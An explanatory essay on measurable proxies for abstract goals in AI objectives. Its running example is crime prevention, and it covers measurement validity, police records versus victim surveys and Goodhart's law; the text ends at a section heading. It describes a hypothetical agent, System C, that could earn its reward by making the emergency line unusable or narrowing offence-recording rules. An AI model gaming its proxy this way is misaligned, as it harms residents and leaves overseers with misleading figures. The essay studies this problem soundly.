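# Specifying measurable proxies for abstract human goals in AI objectives

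## What it means to give an AI system a measurable stand-in for a goal

A measurable proxy is a quantity that the designers of an AI system can record, and that they use in place of a goal they cannot record. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), illustrated the gap between the two with policing. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* he set the goal of reducing reported crimes, which is easy to measure, beside the goal of actually preventing crime, which is hard to measure. The essay has five such pairs:

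| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping that person work out what is true |
| Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty | Increasing that person's knowledge of the world |
| Improving the life satisfaction that someone reports | Helping that person live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing that person's effective control over resources |

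Trial and error works for the goals in the left-hand column. Christiano gives the example of a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or can build a model of Bob's behaviour and use it to find the action that wins his vote. Neither method will help Bob decide whether he ought to vote for Alice, because he gets no result showing whether each attempt at an answer was right. Machine learning is trial and error on a very large scale, and it needs a score for every attempt.

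A police department can give a machine the count of reported crimes as that score, but it cannot directly supply a count of prevented crimes. When someone reports a crime, an officer records it, and a program can count the records by street and by week. A prevented crime leaves no record. The number prevented is the number of crimes that would have happened without the police's efforts minus the number that did happen, and nobody can observe the first number. A controlled trial that adds patrols in some districts but not in others can estimate the difference, but the estimate arrives months later, covers a whole programme rather than a single decision, and still depends on some recorded outcome.

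Current AI systems can take "prevent crime" as an instruction, but the difficulty of using a measurable stand-in for that goal remains. They learned how to act on instructions from recorded text and human judgements, and their operators will still check their work against crime figures.

### Terms

The *goal* is what the people responsible for a system want it to bring about, whether or not anyone can measure it. In the running example, the goal is to prevent crime.

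A *construct* is an abstract quantity that people can only infer from what they observe. Public safety is a construct, and so, for practical purposes, is the true amount of crime in a district, since no one sees all of it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and the risk that a defendant will reoffend as other examples. They warn that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its measure as the same thing, which makes any mismatch between them hard to see.

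A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal or a construct. Familiar examples in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* include test scores for education, step counts for health, gross domestic product for welfare, and citation counts for good research. The common proxies for crime are reported crimes, incidents that officers discover on patrol, and arrests.

Using a proxy means assuming something about how it relates to the construct. Jacobs and Wallach spell out the assumptions for income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. Measuring a person's status by their recorded income assumes that status equals income and that recorded income equals actual income, and either assumption may be false. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) therefore treats a proxy as a special case of a measurement model, which is a statement of how observed data relate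 to something unobserved.

The same exercise works for crime. Let *C* be the number of crimes in a district in a year and *q* the share of them that residents report, so that reported crimes are *R* = *qC*. Anyone who reads a fall in *R* as a fall in *C* assumes that *q* did not change. If residents report half of 1,000 crimes, the count is 500. The count drops to 400 if crime falls to 800 and the reporting share stays the same, but also if crime stays at 1,000 and residents lose faith in the police and report only 40 per cent. If a good programme cuts crime to 800 while gaining enough trust to raise reporting to 65 per cent, the count rises to 520 and the programme looks like a failure.

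Real figures also diverge in this way. The Presley Center (2026), a research centre at the University of California, Riverside, compared two American sources on rape and sexual assault. Between 2022 and 2023, the rate in official police statistics fell from 0.45 to 0.40 incidents per 1,000 people, while the estimate from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a sample of the public about crimes they have suffered, rose from 0.40 to 0.78. The Center concludes that the police may have heard of and recorded fewer incidents than took place. But the survey is also a proxy. Its 2022 figure was below the police figure, which could not happen if the survey counted every incident and the police only some.

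Some of the gap between a proxy and a goal comes from practical limits. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* lists limited time and resources and the absence of long-term information. For example, a journal deciding whether to accept a paper cannot yet know whether the finding will replicate. Similarly, a police department has to assign tonight's patrols, while the effect of a youth programme will take ten years to appear.

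The *target variable* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Employers who want software to find "good" employees must first define "good" in terms of something on record. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that data mining requires turning an often vague problem into a specific question about a measurable quality, and that reasonable people will disagree about which quality. In an example from *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), an employer hiring sales staff may choose sales figures because they are easier to monitor than whether an applicant is personable. The makers of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts, defined reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years.

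In practice, the choice of proxy depends heavily on what data already exist. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they pick target variables. The interviewees mostly started with the data they had, trying one candidate and then swapping it for another. They weighed validity (whether the variable captures the concept) against simplicity, how well a model could predict the variable, whether it would carry over to other settings, and what it would cost. A target variable can therefore be chosen because it is predictable, even where another would be closer to the goal.

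The *objective* is the quantity that a system's training or planning is designed to maximize or minimize. It is easily confused with the target variable. For a model that forecasts next week's reported crimes, the target variable is the number of reports, while the objective is the error between forecast and outcome, which training minimizes. This training is not designed to lower the number of crimes. If engineers instead build a program that earns a reward whenever reports fall, the number of reports becomes the objective.

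*Optimisation pressure* is how widely and how effectively a system searches for options that score well on its objective. A program that chooses between two patrol routes exerts much less than one that can compare millions of plans, including plans no police officer has thought of. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between easily measured goals and other goals because it allows a search over a huge number of strategies.

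### Three uses of a proxy

One use of a proxy is as the thing a model predicts. PredPol, a commercial program for directing police patrols that Los Angeles and other US cities adopted, borrows its mathematics from the study of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its estimate of the crime rate in region *r* at time *t*:

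$$\text{rate}(r, t) = b + \sum_{u < t} k \, d \, e^{-d(t - u)}$$

Here *b* is the region's background rate, *u* runs over the times of earlier incidents there, *k* sets how strongly one incident raises the expectation of more, and *d* sets how fast that effect fades. The formula's only inputs are incident records, so, as Ensign and colleagues point out, it forecasts where people will report or discover incidents, which may differ from where crime will happen. The borrowed mathematics worked better for earthquakes, since crime has no equivalent of the seismograph. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes the explanation that seismographs are everywhere, so an earthquake enters the record wherever it strikes.

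A proxy can also be a number by which someone judges performance after the fact. Under Compstat, a management practice that many American police forces use, commanders answer for the crime figures in their districts. Eckhouse, who studied its incentives, notes that a department can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", which means it has concluded that the crime did not occur. The people being judged therefore have some control over the number. Accuracy tests judge software in a similar way, and they inherit the flaws of the proxy. If arrests are a racially skewed picture of crime, and engineers use arrests both to train a model and to test it, the test score reflects how well the model predicts arrests. In that situation, Passi and Barocas write, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes about crime.

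The remaining use is as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to plan patrols this way. In one of them, by Barbosa and colleagues, the program receives a reward when a patrol is present where a crime is happening, and a penalty when a crime happens with no patrol there. This rewards attendance, which may or may not go with prevention. The program receives the full reward for a patrol standing beside a burglary in progress, but nothing for one that deters a burglar by being visible.

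A department can use a single count of reported crimes in all these roles, but a bad proxy has different consequences in each. A knowledgeable officer may notice that a forecast is flawed and discount it. A flawed yardstick gives people a reason to move the number by whatever means they have, and a flawed reward leads the software to do so. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with a goal once it becomes a target, applies most directly to yardsticks and rewards.

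### Three imagined systems

The following systems all serve the same goal, preventing crime in one city. They differ in how much they decide.

System A forecasts how many crimes residents will report in each part of the city next week and prints a ranked list for a human commander. She decides where officers go and what they do there, and she can ignore the list. Police already use similar tools, such as the knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England that *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites as an example of mapping crime "hotspots". *A Fuzzy Logic Framework for Community-Aware Crime Hotspot Detection* (2026) treats such prediction as decision support, distinct from automated enforcement, and adds that hotspot policing is not crime prevention by itself. With System A, any prevention depends on the commander, and the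 software puts almost no optimisation pressure on the crime count.

System B operates without the commander. Each day it sends patrols to the places with the highest forecasts, adds the results to its data, and retrains. The data include both incidents that residents report and incidents that patrolling officers discover. Officers discover incidents only where System B sends them, so its past decisions shape the evidence for its next ones. Ensign and colleagues analyse this type of cycle mathematically, and Semsar and colleagues simulate 300 days of one for Baltimore.

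The goal can also change while such a system is being designed. Ensign and colleagues introduce predictive policing as a way to allocate officers "to best prevent crime", but their formal definition allocates them "to detect crime". They count an allocation as successful if each region's share of the police matches its share of the crime, and they justify this with the example of a force that has exactly enough officers to stop every crime. This is a reasonable simplification for a mathematical model, but a city that adopted it would be assuming that officers prevent crime in proportion to their presence and that the effect is the same in every district.

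System C is an agent, meaning software that plans and carries out actions. The city tells it to prevent crime and lets it direct patrols, spend money on social programmes, run the emergency phone line, draft rules for recording offences and write to residents. Its designers reward it for each fall in reported crime. It could earn that reward by lighting dark streets or treating addiction, but also by making the phone line slow and unpleasant to use or narrowing the rules on what counts as an offence. No current police system has this range of powers. System C illustrates what a proxy has to withstand when a capable system can act on almost anything that affects the proxy.

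### Value specification and the open questions

Designers could forbid System C to touch the phone line or the recording rules, but objectionable ways of reducing crime would remain, such as a curfew for all young men or cameras in every home. Those would lower the true number of crimes along with the reported number. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke (2020), *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, argued that for a law-enforcement AI there is no sharp line between measures most people would welcome, such as education programmes or cutting lead pollution, and using technology to rewire human brains for perfect obedience. Ruling out the bad options seems to require an account of liberty, privacy, fairness and much else besides crime.

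*Value specification* is the problem of giving an AI system an objective that captures everything people care about. In the same discussion, the researcher Rohin Shah attributed the scenario in Christiano's essay to a failure of value specification, in which people do not manage to specify what they want and so build systems that pursue proxies for it. The first question raised by the crime example is whether specifying a proxy for a single goal is the much smaller job it appears to be, or whether a good enough proxy for preventing crime would have to contain the whole of human values.

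A second question is whether there is a general solution that would work for health and schooling as well as crime, so that designers would not have to fix each proxy by hand.

The third concerns systems like A and B, which police forces and other public bodies are using now, with proxies known to be partial. Clarke had cited biased predictive policing as an example of the harm that easily measured goals can do. Shah doubted that the case was so clear. He asked whether people would, on reflection, prefer higher crime and higher costs with only human bias to lower crime and lower costs with a biased algorithm. Clarke granted the point, but replied that one should also weigh whether choosing the algorithm would entrench it or set a precedent for others. They disagreed about when a partial measure is good enough to use, and neither had the figures to settle the policing case.

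## Whether a measure captures the concept it stands for

Social scientists measured things they could not observe, such as intelligence and political ideology, long before anyone trained software on the results. They start with a construct, such as the amount of burglary in a city. They then choose an *operationalisation*, a procedure that turns the construct into numbers, such as counting the burglaries police record each year per 1,000 households. A measurement model links the construct to these numbers and allows for errors.

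Jacobs and Wallach introduce such models with a person's height. Each reading equals the true height plus an error:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

If errors in measuring someone's height with a ruler come from an unsteady hand and average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the average of a million profiles is still too high. Crime records have a similar bias because victims report some kinds of crime far less often than others, and collecting more records leaves the same gaps.

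Of *C* crimes, victims report a share *q*, and the police enter a share *r* of those reports as crimes. The recorded number is then

$$R = r \, q \, C$$

Only *R* appears in police figures, so they cannot show which of the other quantities changed.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whose rating, from a statistical model based on his pupils' test scores, was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Crime records can be unreliable too. Sergio Diaz, a former police chief interviewed by the Presley Center, said that the property-crime categories leave significant room for interpretation, so two clerks might code the same incident differently. A reliable count can still be badly wrong. If a police force records exactly half of all burglaries every year,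 its count will be half the true number, although it will show the trend correctly.

*Validity* is the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Psychologists used to check it by comparing the measure with a criterion, an outcome they accepted as the real thing. For example, an employer can check an aptitude test by comparing scores with later job performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that when no available criterion is fully adequate, researchers must derive several predictions from the test's proposed meaning and see which ones hold.

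In one hypothetical example, a test's scores rise with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a person is. If it measures ambition, they should correlate with social class and career aims. The correlation with tenseness is 0.45 and the correlations with class and career aims are negligible, so anxiety is the better interpretation, though no single result proves it and further evidence could overturn it.

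Later writers divided this work into several kinds of validity. *Content validity* requires a measure to cover the whole construct and nothing outside it. The FBI's crime reports have traditionally focused on eight categories: murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny, motor vehicle theft and arson. The total of these eight leaves out fraud, bribery and drug dealing, so it lacks content validity as a measure of all crime.

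*Convergent validity* is agreement between different ways of measuring the same construct. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed it on a continuum with reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods. Two officers who classify the same incident reports are using almost the same method, so their agreement mainly shows reliability. Police records and a household survey are much more independent, so agreement between them is stronger evidence of validity.

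Even then, one cause may distort both measures. Sparrow (2015), in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, asks police chiefs to imagine a department in which reported crime is falling fast and surveys show rising confidence in the police, but fewer people answer the surveys. Residents may have given up on the department, so that they no longer report crimes and most of those who still answer the surveys are its supporters.

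A measure also needs *discriminant validity*, which means that it does not agree with measures of other constructs more closely than the relation between the constructs would explain. Campbell and Fiske cited a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test meant to capture the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test. The scores depended far more on the method of measurement than on the trait.

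The same check works on crime figures. Suppose recorded burglary across a city's districts correlates closely with recorded drug offences but only weakly with the burglary residents report in a survey. The police figures would then reflect something the two sets of records share, probably where officers spend their time. Drug figures are especially likely to reflect police activity, since American drug arrests rose from about 581,000 in 1980 to more than 1.58 million in 2000 while authorities were expanding drug enforcement.

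A measure has *predictive validity*, as Jacobs and Wallach use the term, if it predicts other things that are related to the construct but were not used to build the measure. A good burglary count, for example, should correlate with insurance claims and lock sales. This differs from ordinary predictive accuracy, because System A, the imagined forecasting tool, could predict next week's burglary reports almost perfectly even if the reports were a poor measure of burglary.

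Jacobs and Wallach also include *consequential validity*, an idea from the psychologist Samuel Messick, which concerns the effects of using a measure. A published ranking of dangerous districts may bring more patrols to those districts, so that police stop residents more often and record more of their minor offences. Jacobs and Wallach hold that nobody should use a measure in a setting where its effects would compromise values that people want to uphold. Even a perfectly accurate burglary count could fail this requirement, because the requirement concerns how a measure is used more than the measure itself.

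Few people carry out such checks in full. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that most researchers have ignored Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown. Crime researchers at least have two large sources that work in different ways.

### Police records and victim surveys

In Portland, Oregon, those two sources moved in opposite directions in the early 1970s. Police records showed burglary rising, while surveys that asked residents about crimes they had suffered showed it falling. The surveys also asked whether victims had told the police, which makes it possible to fill in most of the measurement model:

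| Burglary in Portland | 1971–72 | 1973–74 |
|---|---|---|
| Police records, per 1,000 households (*R*) | 50 | 56 |
| Victim surveys, per 1,000 households (*C*) | 151 | 127 |
| Share that victims said they reported (*q*) | 50% | 70% |
| Reported burglaries this implies (*qC*) | 76 | 89 |
| Share of those in police records (*r*) | 66% | 63% |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. Burglary fell by about 16 per cent, but victims became so much more willing to report it that the police heard of more cases. A program rewarded for lowering recorded burglary would have received a penalty for those years, and one trained to forecast burglary would have learned an upward trend.

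The table does not explain why about a third of the burglaries that victims said they had reported are missing from the police figures in both periods. Officers may have classified some as vandalism or never written them up, and some victims may have mistakenly dated an older burglary to the survey period. Differences between the two surveys could also account for part of the fall in the survey figures. But the share of burglaries reported to the police rose so much that it explains the police trend better than an increase in burglary does.

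In the American figures on rape and sexual assault, the police rate fell between 2022 and 2023 while the survey rate rose. This survey rate very probably covers only the incidents that victims said they had reported to the police, although the Presley Center presents it as an estimate of all victimisation. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which publishes the survey, put the total at about 1.9 per 1,000 people aged 12 or over in 2022 and 1.7 in 2023. Victims said they had reported roughly 21 per cent of incidents in 2022 and 46 per cent in 2023. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives about 0.40 and 0.78, the survey rates that the Center cites.

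On this reading, the estimated total of sexual violence fell slightly, the amount that victims said they had reported rose sharply, and the amount in police records fell. The figures are therefore not evidence that sexual violence nearly doubled. The police rates of 0.45 and 0.40 imply a recording share *r* of about 113 per cent for 2022 and 51 per cent for 2023. A share above 100 per cent is impossible, so the two sources cannot both be covering the same incidents accurately. Few people in any survey sample disclose a rape, so the estimates can also jump from year to year by chance. These figures support only a weak conclusion, unlike the Portland figures, which support a fairly definite one about burglary.

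Victim surveys also miss some crimes, because they depend on people's willingness to talk to an interviewer and cannot reach anyone who has been murdered. Police records therefore can't be judged simply by whether they match the survey. Cronbach and Meehl warned against treating one measure as the truth when checking another. In one of their examples, a psychologist checks a test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's opinion, but the opinion is no better established than the test, since it turns out to rest on a patient's having straightened a desk blotter.

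People can still come to trust one measure more than another over time. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feeling of heat, then came to trust them over the feeling because their readings were more consistent and fitted a theory of heat. Police records are much better than surveys for measuring murder, but for most crimes surveys have the advantage of including what victims never report. Sparrow estimates that overall victimisation is two to three times the reported rate.

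### Crimes that did not happen

A survey can detect a burglary that the police never heard of, because the victim remembers it, but it cannot detect a burglary that was prevented. A prevented burglary is a *counterfactual*, an event that would have happened under other circumstances. Even if every crime were recorded perfectly, we would not know *C*₀, the number of crimes that a district with a prevention programme would have had without it.

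Evaluators usually estimate *C*₀ from similar places that did not have the programme. This works only if the programme does not affect those places. Suppose residents of one district fit better locks and burglaries there fall from 100 a year to 80, while burglaries in the district next door rise from 100 to 120. An evaluator who uses the neighbouring district to estimate *C*₀ will credit the locks with preventing 40 burglaries. If burglars simply moved next door, the locks prevented none across the city as a whole.

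Schneider, in *Neighborhood-Based Antiburglary Strategies*, noted that when some residents protect themselves, as in Portland's programme, offenders may choose others, and the total volume of crime may not fall. Such displacement is not inevitable. Diaz recalled that crime in New York in the 1990s was "not simply displaced", though this was a practitioner's judgement and he gave no measurements. Displaced crime is less likely to reach a more distant comparison district, but that district is also likely to resemble the first one less.

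Comparing a district with its own past has another flaw. Sparrow defines success in crime control as spotting problems early and suppressing them before they do much harm, and he points out that this would not produce large yearly reductions. A department that let car theft climb to 500 cases and then brought it down to 300 could announce a 40 per cent fall. If another department noticed a new gang when there were only 50 cases and held the number there, its figures would show no improvement, although its residents would have lost far fewer cars.

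### A test of what a model predicts

When a model learns from flawed records, it may predict something its designers did not intend. Measuring its accuracy will not reveal this if the test data have the same flaws. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for this problem, which works for models that give the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

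The user of the test names one or more *permissible proxies*, which are recorded outcomes that could reasonably stand in for the real target, and an *impermissible proxy*, which is something the model should not be predicting, such as race. Let $L_Y$ be the model's loss, a measure of its error, when one treats its output as a prediction of *Y*. The null hypothesis is that the model predicts the impermissible proxy $\tilde{Y}$ at least as well as it predicts one or more of the permissible proxies $Y_j$:

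$$H_0: \; E[L_{\tilde{Y}}] \le E[L_{Y_j}] \text{ for at least one } j$$

The model has to overturn this hypothesis in order to pass. With a single permissible proxy, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside part of the data and use it to convert the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. The technique, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to the scores.
2. For each person in the remaining data, calculate the loss on each outcome.
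3. Subtract the loss on the permissible proxy from the loss on the impermissible one.
4. Apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they lean towards the positive side.

If the *p*-value is at or below the chosen threshold, the result is "discriminant" and the model passes. Otherwise the result is "indiscriminant", which Coston treats as inconclusive because a small sample could also produce it. If there are several permissible proxies, the procedure ranks the losses for each person and tests whether the impermissible proxy ranks worse, on average, than it would with randomly shuffled labels.

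Coston tried this on records of American law students. She trained a standard model on admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year law grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race, because it predicted race better than any of the three proxies for 91 per cent of students. A second model, trained with a technique meant to remove information about race, also failed.

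Coston tested COMPAS, the American tool for scoring defendants, using re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy, while stressing how poor a measure of offending it is. The scores failed the test when the impermissible proxy was being under 25, with a *p*-value close to 1. They also narrowly failed when it was race, with a *p*-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025 after a correction for running two tests, although an appendix to the paper lists this comparison as a pass.

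These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test is sensitive to how common each outcome is. Coston calibrates each outcome separately to remove such effects, but one remains. After calibration, a model that outputs random numbers can do no better than give every student the average probability, which is 93 per cent for being white (the share in the data) and 50 per cent for having above-median grades. Under log loss, a standard measure of error, a white student then has a loss of −ln 0.93 = 0.07 on race and −ln 0.5 = 0.69 on grades. The random numbers would therefore appear to predict race better than grades for the 93 per cent of students who are white, which is close to the figure Coston obtained from a real model.

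The same thing happened in one of her additional checks, where she tested the standard model against high family income, which about 8 per cent of applicants had. The model gave a random high-income applicant a higher score than a random other applicant 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. The equivalent figure for final grades was 65 per cent. Yet the model still failed, because its loss was lower on income than on grades for 92 per cent of applicants. The same effect probably contributes to the COMPAS result on age, since people under 25 were a minority of the defendants.

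Coston's concern about race in the law-school model may still be right. The equivalent figure for race was 89 per cent, against 63 per cent for first-year grades, and that comparison does not depend on how common each outcome is. The second model's failure is harder to interpret because its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, down from 0.39 in the standard model. Comparing each loss with the loss from always guessing the average would do much to separate what a model has learned from the effect of how common each outcome is.

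The version for several proxies has a separate gap. If the impermissible proxy ranked third of four for every student, its average rank would be worse than chance. The model would then pass, even though it predicted that proxy better than one of the permissible ones and the stated null hypothesis was still true.

Even if the test were repaired, the user would still have to choose a permissible proxy. As Coston acknowledges, a model could pass because it predicts re-arrest better than race, even if re-arrest is a bad measure of crime. The COMPAS data also cover only defendants whom courts released. No record shows what the detained defendants would have done if released, which is another counterfactual.

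### Weighting crimes by their harm

A simple count treats a stolen bicycle and a murder as one crime each. A crime harm index instead gives each type of offence a weight and adds up the results:

$$H = \sum_i w_i n_i$$

Here *nᵢ* is the number of recorded offences of type *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight for that type. Some indices base the weights on the usual prison sentence for each offence. Suppose shop theft has a weight of 1 and serious assault a weight of 300. If a city goes from 1,000 shop thefts and 10 serious assaults to 800 thefts and 14 assaults, its crime count falls by 19 per cent, from 1,010 to 814, but its harm index rises by 25 per cent, from 4,000 to 5,000. The rise in the index matches what most residents would probably say, which is that the city had become more dangerous.

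The index still depends on recorded offences, and it can make gaps in the records matter more. Rape usually has a high weight and a low reporting rate. If victims come to trust the police and report more rapes, the index will rise steeply even if the number of rapes stays the same. Sparrow notes that successful campaigns against hidden crimes often begin by deliberately increasing reports, so the departments that take these crimes most seriously could score worse on a harm index.

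Weights based on court sentences also reflect the courts' view of how serious each crime is. Sparrow observes that communities often care most about problems outside the serious-crime figures, and that a single unsolved case can affect a neighbourhood's sense of safety far more than its share of any total would suggest. The index gives no weight to the harm that policing causes unless somebody adds it.

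### When people disagree about the concept

Two people can accept every figure about a city and still disagree about how much crime it has, because they disagree about what to count. The Presley Center separates acts that most societies condemn, such as murder, from acts that are offences only because a legislature prohibited them. Countries set different minimum drinking ages, for example, so drinking at a given age can be an offence in one country and legal in another. A better survey would count underage drinkers more accurately, but it could not show whether they belong in a measure of public safety.

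Jacobs and Wallach borrow a term from philosophy, *essentially contested*, for concepts that people understand in several conflicting ways. Their example is fairness. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true, and when the groups' reoffending rates differ, a tool like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards. The two sides had different ideas of what fairness requires, and further analysis of the scores could not settle which idea to adopt.

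People can disagree in a similar way about whether the burdens of policing count against public safety. Suppose a search programme prevents 200 robberies a year but requires 20,000 extra searches, mostly of people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who defines public safety as freedom from crime will say the programme made the city safer but placed a burden on the people searched. Someone who thinks safety includes being able to walk home without the police searching you will subtract the searches from the gain, and may conclude that the city became less safe. Sparrow lists the burdens and side effects of police tactics among the things that crime-reduction figures leave out.

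Better data can narrow this argument. If a trial showed that the searches prevented no robberies, both people would probably oppose them. If it showed that people stopped reporting crimes after officers searched them, the first person might reconsider whether robberies had really fallen. An apparent clash of values is often partly a disagreement about facts.

Even if the trial confirms the 200 robberies, the city must still decide how many searches are worth making to prevent one robbery, and neither police records nor victim surveys contain the answer. The city could ask its residents, but those who fear robbery and the young men whom officers keep stopping would probably give different answers. Averaging the answers would still mean deciding how much each person's view should count.

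Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate such choices openly, as questions of value, because the people a system affects can rarely take part once the debate is expressed mathematically. A designer who leaves a consideration out of the objective is still making a choice about it. For example, a program rewarded only for each fall in recorded robberies gives the 20,000 searches a weight of zero.

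## What happens to a measure once it is optimised

Researchers usually check a measure's validity while nobody has much to gain from changing it, and that validity may not last once someone does. In 1975, in a humorous aside at a conference in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Governments had been setting targets for monetary quantities that had moved in step with the rest of the economy. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the shocks of 1973–74 would have weakened such relationships anyway, but that they broke down most severely for the quantities governments had chosen as targets.

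*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that a statistical pattern can be genuine but depend on the institutions that were operating when people collected the data. For example, residents may report half of all burglaries year after year while the police have no reason to discourage reporting. If the city starts promoting commanders whose counts fall, it gives the police a reason to discourage it.

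Donald Campbell, the psychologist who had worked with Fiske on validity, made a similar claim about social statistics. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This goes further than Goodhart's remark because it includes harm to the process being measured. When an officer leaves a burglary out of the records, the statistic becomes less accurate and the victim also goes without an investigation. Campbell had already warned in 1969 that public use of such indicators would lead to politically motivated changes in record keeping. *Getting the Crime Rate Down* quotes this warning and examines crime records from the District of Columbia and other cities for such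 changes.

The familiar short form of Goodhart's law, which dates from 1997, does not explain how a measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A police department needs to know which one it faces, because correcting for noise will not stop a commander from falsifying records.

### Choosing the best score from many

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever a measure has some random error, because picking the option with the highest score selects partly for the goal and partly for errors that happen to raise the score.

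Suppose a police department uses a simulation to score 1,000 patrol plans and picks the plan with the highest score. Each plan's score is *M* = *G* + *E*, where *G* is the amount of crime the plan would really prevent and *E* is an independent error. *G* is scaled so that both *G* and *E* follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

1. The variances add up to 2, so the standard deviation of the scores is √2, or about 1.41.
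2. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best score is therefore about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6.
3. Since *G* and *E* vary equally, on average half of any score comes from the goal:

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(E)} \, m = \frac{m}{2}$$

The chosen plan therefore has an expected goal value of about 2.3, only half its score. If the department could rank the plans by *G* itself, it could expect 3.2, so it loses about 30 per cent of the possible benefit. The chosen plan is still expected to do far better than one picked at random, which has an expected value of 0.

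Manheim and Garrabrant consider some loss of this kind unavoidable with any inexact measure. But the disappointment is easy to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends "just use Bayes", which here means halving every score. This leaves the ranking unchanged, but the correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one plan scores 4 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5. The formula gives expected goal values of 1 and 2, so the department should choose the plan with the lower score.

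### When a few errors are enormous

The result is very different if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extremely large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, most of the simulation's errors might be small, but a few plans might trigger a software fault that deletes thousands of simulated crimes.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study someone who accepts only options that score above a threshold and raises that threshold without limit. They assume the score is the goal value plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options. If the error has a thin enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value keeps rising.

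A plan can get a very high score by having either a large benefit and a fairly large error, or an ordinary benefit and an enormous error. When errors have a heavy tail, the second is far more likely, so the highest score contains almost no information about how well the plan serves the goal.

To see the size of the effect, keep the patrol plans as they were but replace the normal errors with errors that exceed any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*². One error in a hundred is then larger than 10. The expected goal value of the chosen plan is approximately as follows:

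| Plans compared | Ranked by the goal itself | Ranked by score, normal errors | Ranked by score, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

A wider search keeps improving the outcome if the measure's errors are normally distributed, but if they are heavy-tailed, a department that compared a million plans would do worse than one that compared a hundred.

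*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches similar conclusions and adds a worse case, in which the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. This happens when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. A department choosing among its highest-scoring plans would then do better to favour the lower-scoring ones.

Both results depend on how errors behave in practice. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors are probably not independent of the goal, and the scores of the two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also point out that the problem cannot occur if the reward has an upper limit. The percentage fall in reported crime is limited in this way because it cannot exceed 100. But if plans that actually reduce crime cut it by between 2 and 10 per cent, while a broken phone line cuts reports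 by 90 per cent, any search that includes the broken line will select it.

### How the link between measure and goal breaks

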